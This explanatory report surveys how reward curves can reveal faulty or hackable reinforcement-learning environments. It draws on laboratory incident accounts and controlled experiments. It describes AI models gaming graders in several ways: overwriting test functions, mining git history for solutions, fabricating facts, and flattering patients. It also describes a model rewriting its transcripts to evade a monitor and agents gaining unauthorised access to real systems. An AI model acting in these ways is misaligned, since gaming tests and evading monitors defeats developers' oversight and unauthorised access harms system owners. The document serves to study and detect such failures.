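# Statistical detection of anomalous reward curves by task, environment and supplier in reinforcement learning

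## Training environments, suppliers and the reward curves they produce

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI developers now use thousands of tasks, many of them bought from outside companies. Some tasks are faulty. The scoring code may accept a wrong answer, or the model may be able to find a copy of the solution, and training then teaches the model to cheat. Statistical detection of anomalous reward curves is an attempt to find such tasks using data the training run already produces: the model's success rate on each task, how quickly that rate changes, and how much each task changes the model.

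With statistical detection, nobody has to read every task and every attempt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than its review systems could vet them, and that it then flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. Anthropic also found that environments that invite cheating, or that the model cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour in its models.

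### One task, from prompt to update

An environment is one or more training tasks, together with the place where the model acts and the code that scores the result. People in the industry use the term more loosely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI. They found that a coding environment commonly holds a single task, while a replica of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds.

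In a bug-fixing task, for example, the environment contains a copy of a code repository at a commit where some unit tests fail, plus an operating system and tools for editing and running code. The model is prompted to fix the bug. It reads files, edits a few, perhaps runs some code, and stops. This whole attempt is one rollout. The grader then runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if the tests that failed before now pass and those that passed before still pass. Otherwise the reward is 0. The training software might run the same task 16 times from the same starting state. Because the model chooses its words with some randomness, the rollouts differ, and some may pass while others fail.

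In "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a program scores the model's output, whereas earlier methods used a second model trained on human preferences. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the approach's popularity to the DeepSeek-R1 model.

What remains is to turn 16 rewards into a change in the model. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It gives each rollout an advantage, a number that compares the rollout with the others in its group:

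advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes the words in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far one step can go. If 4 of the 16 rollouts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is +3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model, whether it was a good repair or a lucky cheat.

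If all 16 attempts in a group pass, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the attempts are independent and the true pass rate is p, the chance that a group contains at least one pass and one failure is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is about 15% at a pass rate of 1%.

| True pass rate | Groups of 16 that carry a signal | Groups of 64 that carry a signal |
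|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 3% | 38.6% | 85.8% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

These figures come from arithmetic alone, but they are consistent with what buyers ask for. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

Empty groups still use computing time, so many systems filter them out. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 responses to each prompt, discards the groups that all pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, draws twelve candidate prompts for every place in the batch for the same reason. A monitor needs the rewards from before the filter, because pass rates computed only from the remaining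 groups can be misleading. With groups of 16, an environment with a true pass rate of 1% will show 6.7%, and an environment where the model has found a cheat that always works will disappear from the record because all its groups are uniform.

### Four quantities and three levels

The pass rate is the share of rollouts on a task or environment that receive the full reward. The reward curve plots the pass rate, or the average reward for tasks with partial credit, against training steps. A reward jump is the change in either measure from one short window of steps to the next. For example, going from 120 passes in 400 rollouts to 300 in 400 is a jump of 45 percentage points. Learning speed describes a longer stretch of the curve, either as a slope or as the number of steps between two fixed levels, such as 20% and 80%.

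Gradient contribution is the part of a model update that comes from one environment's rollouts. It cannot be calculated from rewards alone, because the gradient is the full list of changes to the model's parameters and does not simply follow the pass rate. An environment with a 100% pass rate contributes nothing through its rewards, however large its share of the rollouts. Response length can also affect the contribution, depending on the algorithm. The original GRPO averages over the words of each response first, so long and short responses count equally, whereas *DAPO* averages over all the words in the group together, which gives long responses more weight.

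A team can compute any of these for a single task, for an environment or task family (a group of similar environments, such as repository bug fixes), or for a supplier (the company, team or open-source project that made the environments). Numbers for a single task are very noisy. If the true pass rate is 50%, 16 rollouts can easily produce anywhere from 4 to 12 passes. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives hard prompts more attempts than easy ones, so the noise also differs from task to task.

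Pooling all environments has the opposite problem, because it hides changes in individual ones. *Marathoner* (2026), which describes an agent for very long tasks, reports its training run with one overall reward curve and one measure of randomness in the model's output. If a run has 1,000 environments of equal size and the pass rate in one of them jumps from 20% to 100%, the overall pass rate rises by 0.08 percentage points, which no one would see.

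Environment-level curves can mislead because the tasks in an environment change. One person told Barber and Denain that a laboratory might discard a task once it reaches a pass rate of about 70% and move on to harder ones. The environment's average then drops even though the model has not got worse.

Grouping reward curves by supplier is useful because environments from one supplier tend to share templates, scripts and staff, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in others. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) mention in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the repository's git log, its record of changes. They do not show the count behind that figure, and they are seeking support for their own auditing team.

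### Who makes the environments

Much of this market is closed to outsiders, and laboratories seldom say how many environments they use, but published collections give a sense of scale. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, lists SWE-Gym, with 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, and Reasoning Gym, which generates over 100 families of problems. *EnvSched* (2026) describes three sets: one with 85 environments and 953 tasks, one with 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios, and one with 1,000 environments. There is pressure to add more. In *Marathoner*, the agent's scores on two outside benchmarks rose consistently as the number of training tasks increased from 1,000 to 8,000.

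Barber and Denain describe several kinds of environment maker. Some start-ups build little else. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, names several, including Fleet, Mechanize, Vmax and Bespoke Labs, and says there are many more. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell human-labelled data, now sell environments as well. The laboratories have in-house teams, and software companies are natural partners for environments built around their own products.

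Investors are still funding suppliers. Dina's *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (2026) reports that the company's backers include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data business, describes UniPat, a firm less than a year old, as reportedly in talks at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Total spending on environments is harder to determine. The press reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year. EconoTimes's *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but that sum covers much more than environments.

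Most of the price quotes Barber and Denain report fall between $200 and $2,000 per task. An exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as a shared one, which gives buyers a reason to accept environments that their competitors also use. One faulty environment can then reach several laboratories. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. If that is right, a bad task usually wastes more money on computing than it cost to buy.

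According to Huxiu, model developers have already blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor, and have begun to run ablations, in which they train with and without a given batch of data and compare the results. An ablation measures the effect of the data directly but requires an extra training run, whereas reward curves are available from the run already under way.

### Three causes of an odd curve

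If an environment's reward stays near zero for 200 steps and then climbs to 90% within 20, the cause may be ordinary learning. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested a mix of tasks that includes some with a 0% success rate, which become learnable after some training steps. A model that learns one general habit, such as running the tests before it stops, could improve on a family of tasks at once.

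The model may also have found an accidental defect and begun reward hacking, which is earning reward without doing the intended task. Git histories are a well-known source of such defects. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, discovered agents searching the repository's history for information about its future state. That happened in evaluation, where a leak makes the score unreliable. In training, the same leak would earn reward every time the model used it, so the model would learn to use it more often.

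Not every defect makes a curve jump. Gupta and Joshi separate random grading errors, which strike regardless of what the model wrote, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. For random errors the effect on the pass rate is easy to write down. If the grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, then

measured pass rate = a + (1 − a − b) × true pass rate

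With both shares at 10%, a curve that should run from 0% to 100% runs from 10% to 90%, and training mostly goes more slowly. Systematic errors that the model can learn to trigger are worse. Across the studies in the survey, they made performance stall or collapse, sometimes even when they were rare at the start. A run with such errors can still look good from its reward curve alone. In one coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed.

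An impossible task, such as a bug fix with a test that no honest solution can pass, has a pass rate of 0% and doesn't affect the model while the rate stays there. Any later rise must come from cheating. But a merely difficult task also stays at 0% for a while, and one founder told Barber and Denain that a zero pass rate doesn't show whether a task is feasible, unless another person has solved it blind.

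The remaining cause is deliberate poisoning, in which someone builds or alters an environment so that training on it teaches unwanted behaviour. Researchers also plant such flaws to study them. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* describes instruction-following environments with hidden rewards for certain keywords, which the company built to learn when and why hacking emerges. A careless grading rule that happened to favour the same keyword would produce the same rewards, and so the same curve. Unlike a careless supplier, however, an attacker can anticipate how a flaw will look on a chart and choose one accordingly.

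### A simple monitor and its limits

rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy*, a documentation page for an open-source monitoring tool, sets out two rules of the simplest sort. One watches the variance of the rewards at each training step. After a warm-up of 50 steps, the tool takes a baseline from the next 20 and freezes it. It issues a warning when the variance exceeds three times the baseline, and a critical alert at six times. The idea is that variance explodes when some rollouts use an exploit and others do not. The other rule collects up to 200 individual rewards and applies Hartigan's dip test, a statistical test of whether a distribution has more than one peak, on the theory that normal and hacked rewards form two clusters.

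Both rules use a single stream of rewards for the whole run, without separating it by environment or supplier. A team could run a separate copy of each rule for each environment, but pass/fail rewards form two clusters whenever the model passes some attempts and fails others, so two peaks would not by themselves indicate an anomaly.

The variance rule is little better. The variance of a 0/1 reward is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so sampling noise aside, it can triple only if the baseline pass rate was below about 9% or above about 91%. The documentation advises a higher threshold for sparse 0/1 rewards, which would reduce false alarms but narrow that range further. With the default setting, the rule gives a warning when a healthy environment improves from 2% to 7%, but not when one goes from 50% to 100% because the model has found a cheat, since the variance then falls to zero.

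## What laboratories have reported about faulty environments in real training runs

Anthropic, Xiaomi and a smaller laboratory called General Reasoning have each described faulty environments in their own training runs. Staff, or language models they used, found the faults by reading the trained model's outputs and actions or by attacking the environments directly. None of the laboratories reports finding a fault from a reward curve. General Reasoning also looked at how scores were distributed at a given moment, the closest any of them came to monitoring reward curves.

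### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview and restarted from an earlier saved copy. Staff had seen two signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, and it was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic traced the notes to environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, and the model had carried the habit over to tasks that didn't mention one. The company also changed the environments to keep the model from learning the same habits again.

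Both signs were in the model's text, and reward curves probably would not have shown them clearly. The notes appeared on tasks that had not taught them, so an odd curve on one of those tasks would have pointed to the wrong environment. The disclaimers earned reward, so the honesty reward curve would have risen, as its designers wanted. The saved copy was made before the model learned the habits, so they were present in training for at most three days. Anthropic does not give the number of training steps or say what first led someone to investigate.

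In an earlier case, the company did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. After that it kept expanding its tools, from a few classifiers to an automated system that reviewed every environment before and during a run. A person still had to rule on every flagged environment, and staff could not keep up.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, and the environments' owners tested and repaired them. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training. Over 10% of the production environments were flagged during the freeze, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration.

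The 10% figure is hard to use because Anthropic does not say how many environments the mix contained or what share of the training they supplied. It also does not separate hackable environments from merely broken ones, or say who made them. The figure covers only what the review found.

Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The monitors missed other flawed environments entirely. Anthropic gives no count of either, though it is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. This matters for any statistical alarm because a reviewer would have to judge that too, with only a jump in the pass rate to go on instead of a transcript. It is always plausible that the pass rate jumped because the model learned something.

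### What the transcript monitors caught and missed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives more detail on the checks applied to Mythos Preview. Before training, the company used an evaluation process to look for reward hacks and for prompts that did not match their rewards, and staff fixed the numerous problems it found. The company has not quantified how well the process works, and it knows that the process missed some faulty environments.

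During training, a separate monitor scanned the model's rollouts. To estimate its recall (the share of real problems it detects), staff tested it on a varied set of realistic reward hacks and on datasets known to cause wider misbehaviour. It reliably detected all the datasets and about 90% of the hacks. A hack counted as detected if the monitor flagged it often enough for staff to rate it a severe issue, even if the monitor missed some instances.

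That is a good result, but it doesn't show how many hacks went unnoticed in the real run. Anthropic does not state how many hacks the test included, and staff could test only the kinds of hack they already knew about.

The monitor mistook one attempt to misuse a tool for inefficiency. It missed another hack because the prompt had described the behaviour as permissible. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop a model from generalising from a permitted cheat to worse conduct. The monitor was also unreliable when the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it, did only the part of a task that would be graded, or found tasks that amounted to "free points".

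A transcript from a free-points task may contain nothing suspicious, since the model does something easy and receives a reward. But its pass rate should be unusually high from the start, so reward statistics might help identify tasks that a reader of transcripts would miss. Anthropic does not report testing this idea.

Staff also tried to defeat the monitor by having Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reliably detected hacks to look more innocent. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but no hack fell below the threshold for a severe issue. When Mythos Preview had up to ten rounds of five variants each and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. The company considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor.

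The April document also reported a technical error that gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If rewards depend on how that reasoning looks, a model may learn to hide what it is considering. The error affected about 8% of episodes, all in three sub-domains: computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In August Anthropic again reported accidental training on chains of thought, which it attributed to several misconfigurations in its environment software.

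Comparisons between task families seem well suited to finding a fault that affects three of them, but Anthropic does not report that rewards in those families looked odd. If the error was there from the first step of a run, the curves would have had no jump. Anthropic removed some text about the environment check and this error to protect intellectual property, so its staff may use reward curves in ways the public version leaves out.

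### Two cases at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models breached the infrastructure of the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems in security evaluations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. OpenAI's new tools monitor model behaviour and are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Training pauses automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert within that window.

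An earlier case involved a faulty reward but no break-in. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to score outputs and encourage a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures than to similar outputs that did not. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used those models' outputs to train further models.

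Comparing the rewards for similar outputs with and without goblins is a sensitive statistical test, but someone has to suspect that goblins affect the reward before running it. The reward curve alone would have appeared to show a model getting better at being nerdy.

### General Reasoning's rolling audit

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. They audited the environments before launch and then every one to three days during the run. Each round covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions (a session is roughly one rollout). By the end they had merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories.

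| Fault | Environments with at least one fix |
|---|---|
| Reference answers, grading criteria or hidden test names shown to the model | 60 |
| Crashes, stalls and limits that killed sessions | 49 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | 34 |
| Constant answers that earned much of the score | 16 |
| Forbidden programs or libraries doing the work in "from scratch" tasks | 15 |
| Solutions recoverable from files, version history or the network | 14 |
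| Rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
| Tables of memorised outputs | 2 |

The table leaves out several smaller or more technical categories, and an environment can appear in more than one row. These numbers are not comparable with Anthropic's 10%, because Zarov and colleagues counted any environment that needed a fix, including for crashes, while Anthropic counted environments that it took out of use until they were repaired.

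Each audit round applied four kinds of check to the logs. Auditors looked for impossible events, such as a session with two final results, and measured how many sessions had failed because of technical errors. They searched for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files or using version-control commands to reach code from after the task's starting point. They also looked for many sessions ending on exactly the same score, which usually means that some constant answer earns it. In addition, the auditors reconstructed what the agents had submitted in the three best sessions in each environment. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

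In one environment, agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with a score of exactly 28.74, which an interpreter got by printing "error" for every program. That was 75% of the best honest score. In a graphics-driver task, the top three scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80% of each came from a driver that always reported failure. The best honest driver scored 0.37.

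These are free points, much like the ones that Anthropic's transcript monitor did not reliably detect. They are the best evidence in any of these accounts that reward data can add something to reading transcripts. However, the check only works on tasks that give partial credit, because pass/fail rewards always cluster. It also covers only one point in time, and Zarov and colleagues do not describe tracking how a cluster grows over training steps.

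They found another suspicious number in a cricket-betting environment by comparing the agents' results with a betting market, a benchmark that few environments have. The agents' bets won 61.8% of the time, against 57.5% for a calibrated market. The model may have remembered match results from its pre-training, the earlier stage in which it learned from large amounts of text.

Average reward can hide a fault in an environment, as it did in OpenSWE, an open collection of bug-fixing tasks. Zarov and colleagues had removed the later version history, which contained the fixes, but in the next audit, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, and the rest averaged 0.05. The overall average was about 0.24, which looks like the result of a hard environment that the model is gradually learning. The difference between the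 two groups is obvious only to someone who already knows which sessions used the network.

The run recorded how fast rewards were changing in each environment. The training software used this learning progress to choose environments, so the model spent less time on those where its performance had levelled off. An environment where the agents were rapidly learning an exploit would therefore have received more training time. The same data could have been used to monitor learning speed, but the published list of audit checks does not include such a monitor.

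Many of the faults in the table would lower a reward curve, so a monitor that looked only for suspicious rises would miss them. If a technical failure returns a score of zero, the training software treats it as a real failure by the model. Zarov and colleagues point out that such zeros tend to follow particular behaviours, so they bias what the model learns. Repairs can also lower rewards. In 23 environments, further fixes were needed for hidden results or for safeguards that had blocked honest work.

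### Audits of released environments

Laboratories do not name the suppliers of their faulty environments, but anyone can inspect an open collection, and Zarov and colleagues found faults in several. SWE-Gym, like OpenSWE, came with the full version history, including the fix. In SWE-smith, the bug was an uncommitted change, so one standard command displayed it and another removed it. SWE-rebench V2 listed the hidden tests by name after each failed submission. Some R2E-Gym tasks had empty problem statements, and 982 tasks in TMax-15K lacked a program they needed.

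Xiaomi's account of its MiMo environments is hard to reconcile with the outside audits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a long screening process. A coding agent attempted each coding task four times, and an auditing agent compared its own judgement of the solutions with the rewards they had received. For every task, staff removed all version history after the starting commit. A "hack agent" then searched the environments for exploits and staff closed the ones it found, repeating the cycle until the agent found no successful exploit in any environment.

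Zarov and colleagues found the finished implementation still on the repository's main branch in 519 of the 2,698 released coding tasks, or 19%. CMLKevin and Sun report a much higher figure, with leaks in the git log in two thirds of environments. They link to an audit of MiMo by Vals AI, an evaluation company, as one of several examples of exploitable tasks, but do not attribute the two-thirds figure to it. The two figures may describe different things, since a log can reveal a hint without containing the whole solution. The 19% is better supported because Zarov and colleagues give a count and identify a specific fault.

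Neither figure measures how often Xiaomi's own models used the leaks, and the released tasks may differ from those in the training run. If the released tasks went through the same screening, the hack agent's final round, which found no problems, missed leaks in almost a fifth of the coding tasks.

Xiaomi also reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so 2% would be about 500 rollouts per step. The true rate could be higher, because on most coding tasks a grader model checked for hacks only in groups that contained both passes and failures. It set a reward to zero when it had evidence that the solution depended on an outside or leaked answer. If an exploit worked every time, all 16 rollouts in the group would pass and the grader would not check them. Such a group adds nothing to the model's update, but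 its hacks could be missing from the count. Offline audits of the rollouts might still catch them.

Xiaomi was unusually open about its training, streaming the runs publicly while they were under way (TechNode, *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs*, 2026) and later publishing a log. But the leak that Zarov and colleagues counted was found in an audit of the released tasks, and they do not mention Xiaomi's training curves.

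Some of Xiaomi's tasks came from licensed data vendors, but the company does not break down the hack rate by source. According to CMLKevin and Sun, vendors supply Chinese laboratories with unreliable environments and the laboratories assign too few people to check them. They base this on conversations with employees and give no fault rates for individual vendors.

Leaky environments may affect models long after someone has closed the leak. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models new coding problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to recover it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the version history, then git's internal storage, then the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. Gui infers from the behavior of these finished models that they learned to do this in training environments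 that did leak, but does not identify which ones. In a sealed environment these searches earn no reward, so they would not raise the reward curve, and a developer would have to read the logs to notice them.

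## Controlled training runs in which the start of reward hacking is known

When a laboratory finds a faulty environment, it seldom knows at which training step the model began to exploit it, so nobody can check what the reward curve did at that point. Several research groups have avoided this problem by building environments with a known flaw and training small models on them. For each rollout, they record the reward and whether the model actually did the task. They use these records to find the onset of hacking, which is the training step at which it becomes established by a stated threshold, and compare it with the reward curve.

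### A flaw in the test code

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on 992 programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real tests, and one that does nothing lets any program pass. The reward is 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles, so a hack earns as much as a correct solution.

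In an earlier version of this environment, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its rollouts. Each training step uses 256 rollouts (16 for each of 16 problems), so at that rate about one rollout every four steps would contain a hack or an attempted hack. That was enough for the model to learn the hack within about 80 to 100 steps. In the later version, the model ended up hacking in all ten runs on the standard problems when no monitor intervened. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once responses that exploit the flaw outnumber correct ones.

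The model was solving about 35% of the problems without hacking when the hacking began. Under the reward rule, the average reward at that point is about 1.55 if nearly all the code compiles, and it approaches 3.5 as the hack spreads to every answer. In the earlier version, trained models overwrote the tests in about 93% of their answers to held-out problems. The visible pass rate therefore more than doubles, and almost any change-point method would detect the rise. But a model that had learned to solve the problems would get the same rewards. To call the rise suspicious, a developer would have to know how well a model of this size can do on these problems without hacking, and developers usually rely on the training run itself to find that out.

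This jump is in the reward curve for the whole set of problems. Each step uses 16 of the 992 problems, so a run of 400 steps visits each problem six or seven times, and a reward curve for a single task would have only that many points.

When Wong and colleagues switched to easier problems, which the untrained model solved 49% of the time instead of 20%, only 60% of runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps changed little. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If one attempt in a group of 16 hacks and the other 15 fail, the hack gets an advantage of +3.87, but if seven other attempts pass honestly, all eight get only +1. The runs that never hacked also show that monitoring rewards can't reveal a flaw the model isn't exploiting, since the reward curve can look normal because the model has not found the flaw yet, or never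 will.

Wong and colleagues built two more environments in which the reward is even less informative. One simulates a medical forum. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion from the patient, and half of the patients' suggestions are wrong. A model that agreed with every patient would average 0.75, as would a model that gave the right answer three quarters of the time and earned nothing on the rest. The average can't distinguish the two models, but counting the rewards of exactly 0.5 would.

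In the other environment, the model writes short biographies and earns reward for detail, correctness and quality. The planted flaw is that detail gets double weight, and the model responds by inventing facts.

| Average score on test biographies | Before training | Trained without the flaw | Trained with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
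| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The reward used in the flawed runs rose from 1.26 to 2.42. The intended reward, which weights the components equally, also rose, from 0.96 to 1.46, so a developer who suspected the weighting and recalculated the total would still have seen an improvement. Plotting the components separately makes the fall in correctness obvious and takes little extra work, but this check isn't possible for a pass/fail test, which has no components.

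### How much onset varies between runs

Ten runs per setting show that onset varies but are too few to measure by how much. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Of these, 305 used the test-overwriting flaw. In the other 20, the grader accepted any program that passed the examples printed in the problem, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of all rollouts hack. If the model solves few problems honestly, this comes later than the point at which hacks outnumber correct answers, so step numbers from the two studies are not directly comparable.

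Eight training recipes were tested on the larger model, with ten runs of each. A recipe means the starting model, the order of the tasks and settings such as the learning rate. To measure how well real runs predict one another, each set of ten was repeatedly split into two groups of five, and the median onset of reward hacking in one group was used to predict the median in the other. The average error was 23.5%. For seven of the recipes, it ranged from 9%, when easy tasks came first, to 45%, when the most hackable tasks came last.

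The eighth recipe, with a lower learning rate, had an error of zero, probably because its runs never reached onset. Such runs are counted as reaching it at the final step, so two sets of them agree perfectly. Without that recipe, the average error is about 27%. These errors are differences between medians of five runs, and single runs will usually differ by more. The same flaw in the same tasks can therefore make the reward jump at quite different steps in two runs that differ only by chance, so a monitor can't rely on the jump happening at a predictable step.

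The simulator that gives *SimHack* its name does better than the real runs. It ignores the model's parameters and keeps three probabilities for each task: that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At every simulated step it draws rollouts from these probabilities, computes advantages much as GRPO does, and shifts the probabilities for all tasks. Leaving out a smoothing term, the shift for each task and behaviour is

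new offset = old offset + learning rate × (A × old offset + b)

where A strengthens or weakens a tendency the task already has, and b is a push from what earned reward on other tasks. The b term is how a hack spreads. Deng and colleagues ranked tasks by the size of this push and found blatant shortcuts at the top. One was a grid-colouring program with the answers for three inputs written in and zero for everything else. Such programs were much rarer at the start than honest mistakes that happened to pass the examples, but they were what eventually took over.

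Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model, then used it to predict the median onset of hacking for each of the eight recipes on the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. The predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs, though some of this advantage comes from averaging over 100 simulated runs instead of five. The method needs reference runs with every hack labelled, so it can forecast when a model will start exploiting a known flaw but cannot reveal an unknown one.

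Several of their findings matter for reading a reward curve:

- Starting with more hacking did not reliably bring an earlier onset. Some models that hacked more before training took longer to be dominated by it.
- More attempts per task brought onset forward, presumably because a rare hack is more likely to turn up. A step with 64 attempts per task also contains four times as many rollouts as one with 16, so an earlier step does not mean that fewer attempts were needed.
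- An easy-to-hard order brought onset forward compared with many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that hard tasks then bunch together late in training, where few correct answers compete with the hacks.
- Four task orders chosen with the simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones, using the same tasks.

The last result makes it harder to compare reward curves between runs, because changing the order of tasks, without changing any environment, can nearly double the time before a flaw shows.

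Deng and colleagues recorded rewards at every step but did not try to detect onset from them. For test overwriting, the reward should jump as it did for Wong and colleagues, because the rule is the same. The flaw with the printed examples should be harder to see, because a wrong program that happens to pass the examples already earns full reward, and it counts as a hack only if it fails every other test. When the model replaces a wrong program that passes some of the other tests with one that hard-codes the outputs, hacking increases but the reward does not change.

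### A judge with a planted preference

Many tasks have no tests to overwrite because a language model grades the answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present CHERRL, a training environment for this case. One judge gives a clean score for quality, from 0 to 1. Another looks only for a particular feature, such as a favoured word, and returns 1 if it is there. The model trains on

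visible reward = clean score + 0.5 × feature present

and never receives the two parts separately. Wang and colleagues tried four features on two datasets, one of general instructions (VerInstruct) and one of health questions (HealthBench), again with Qwen3-4B.

Their rule places the onset where two measures, each smoothed over five steps, both reach a threshold: the average gap between the visible reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut. Because any single threshold would be arbitrary, they combine three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They take the most common of the twelve resulting onsets, and the earliest and latest give an interval.

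| Dataset | Feature rewarded | Onset (interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

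No hacking appeared in the remaining two settings (friendly phrases on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench). Wang and colleagues suspect that the model would need much longer to find those features because they are so rare in answers to such questions.

They explain the differences in timing by the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a good answer contains the feature with the odds that a bad one does, using the first 60 steps, before hacking begins. A value of 0.53 means that the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones. Training that favours good answers then discourages self-praise, so the model is slow to discover that it raises the reward. When the ratio is near 1, training does not discourage the feature in this way.

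Within each dataset, runs with lower ratios had later onsets, as the account predicts. Across all six runs the order doesn't quite hold, because the run with the highest ratio had only the third-earliest onset. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5, and write that the relation held throughout. But at both sizes the format on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than the favoured words on HealthBench and a much later onset. The account may still be right within one kind of task, but it rests on three onsets per dataset, and the spread that Deng and colleagues measured suggests that a repeat could reorder onsets as close as 68 and 91. A developer also couldn't calculate the ratio without a clean score.

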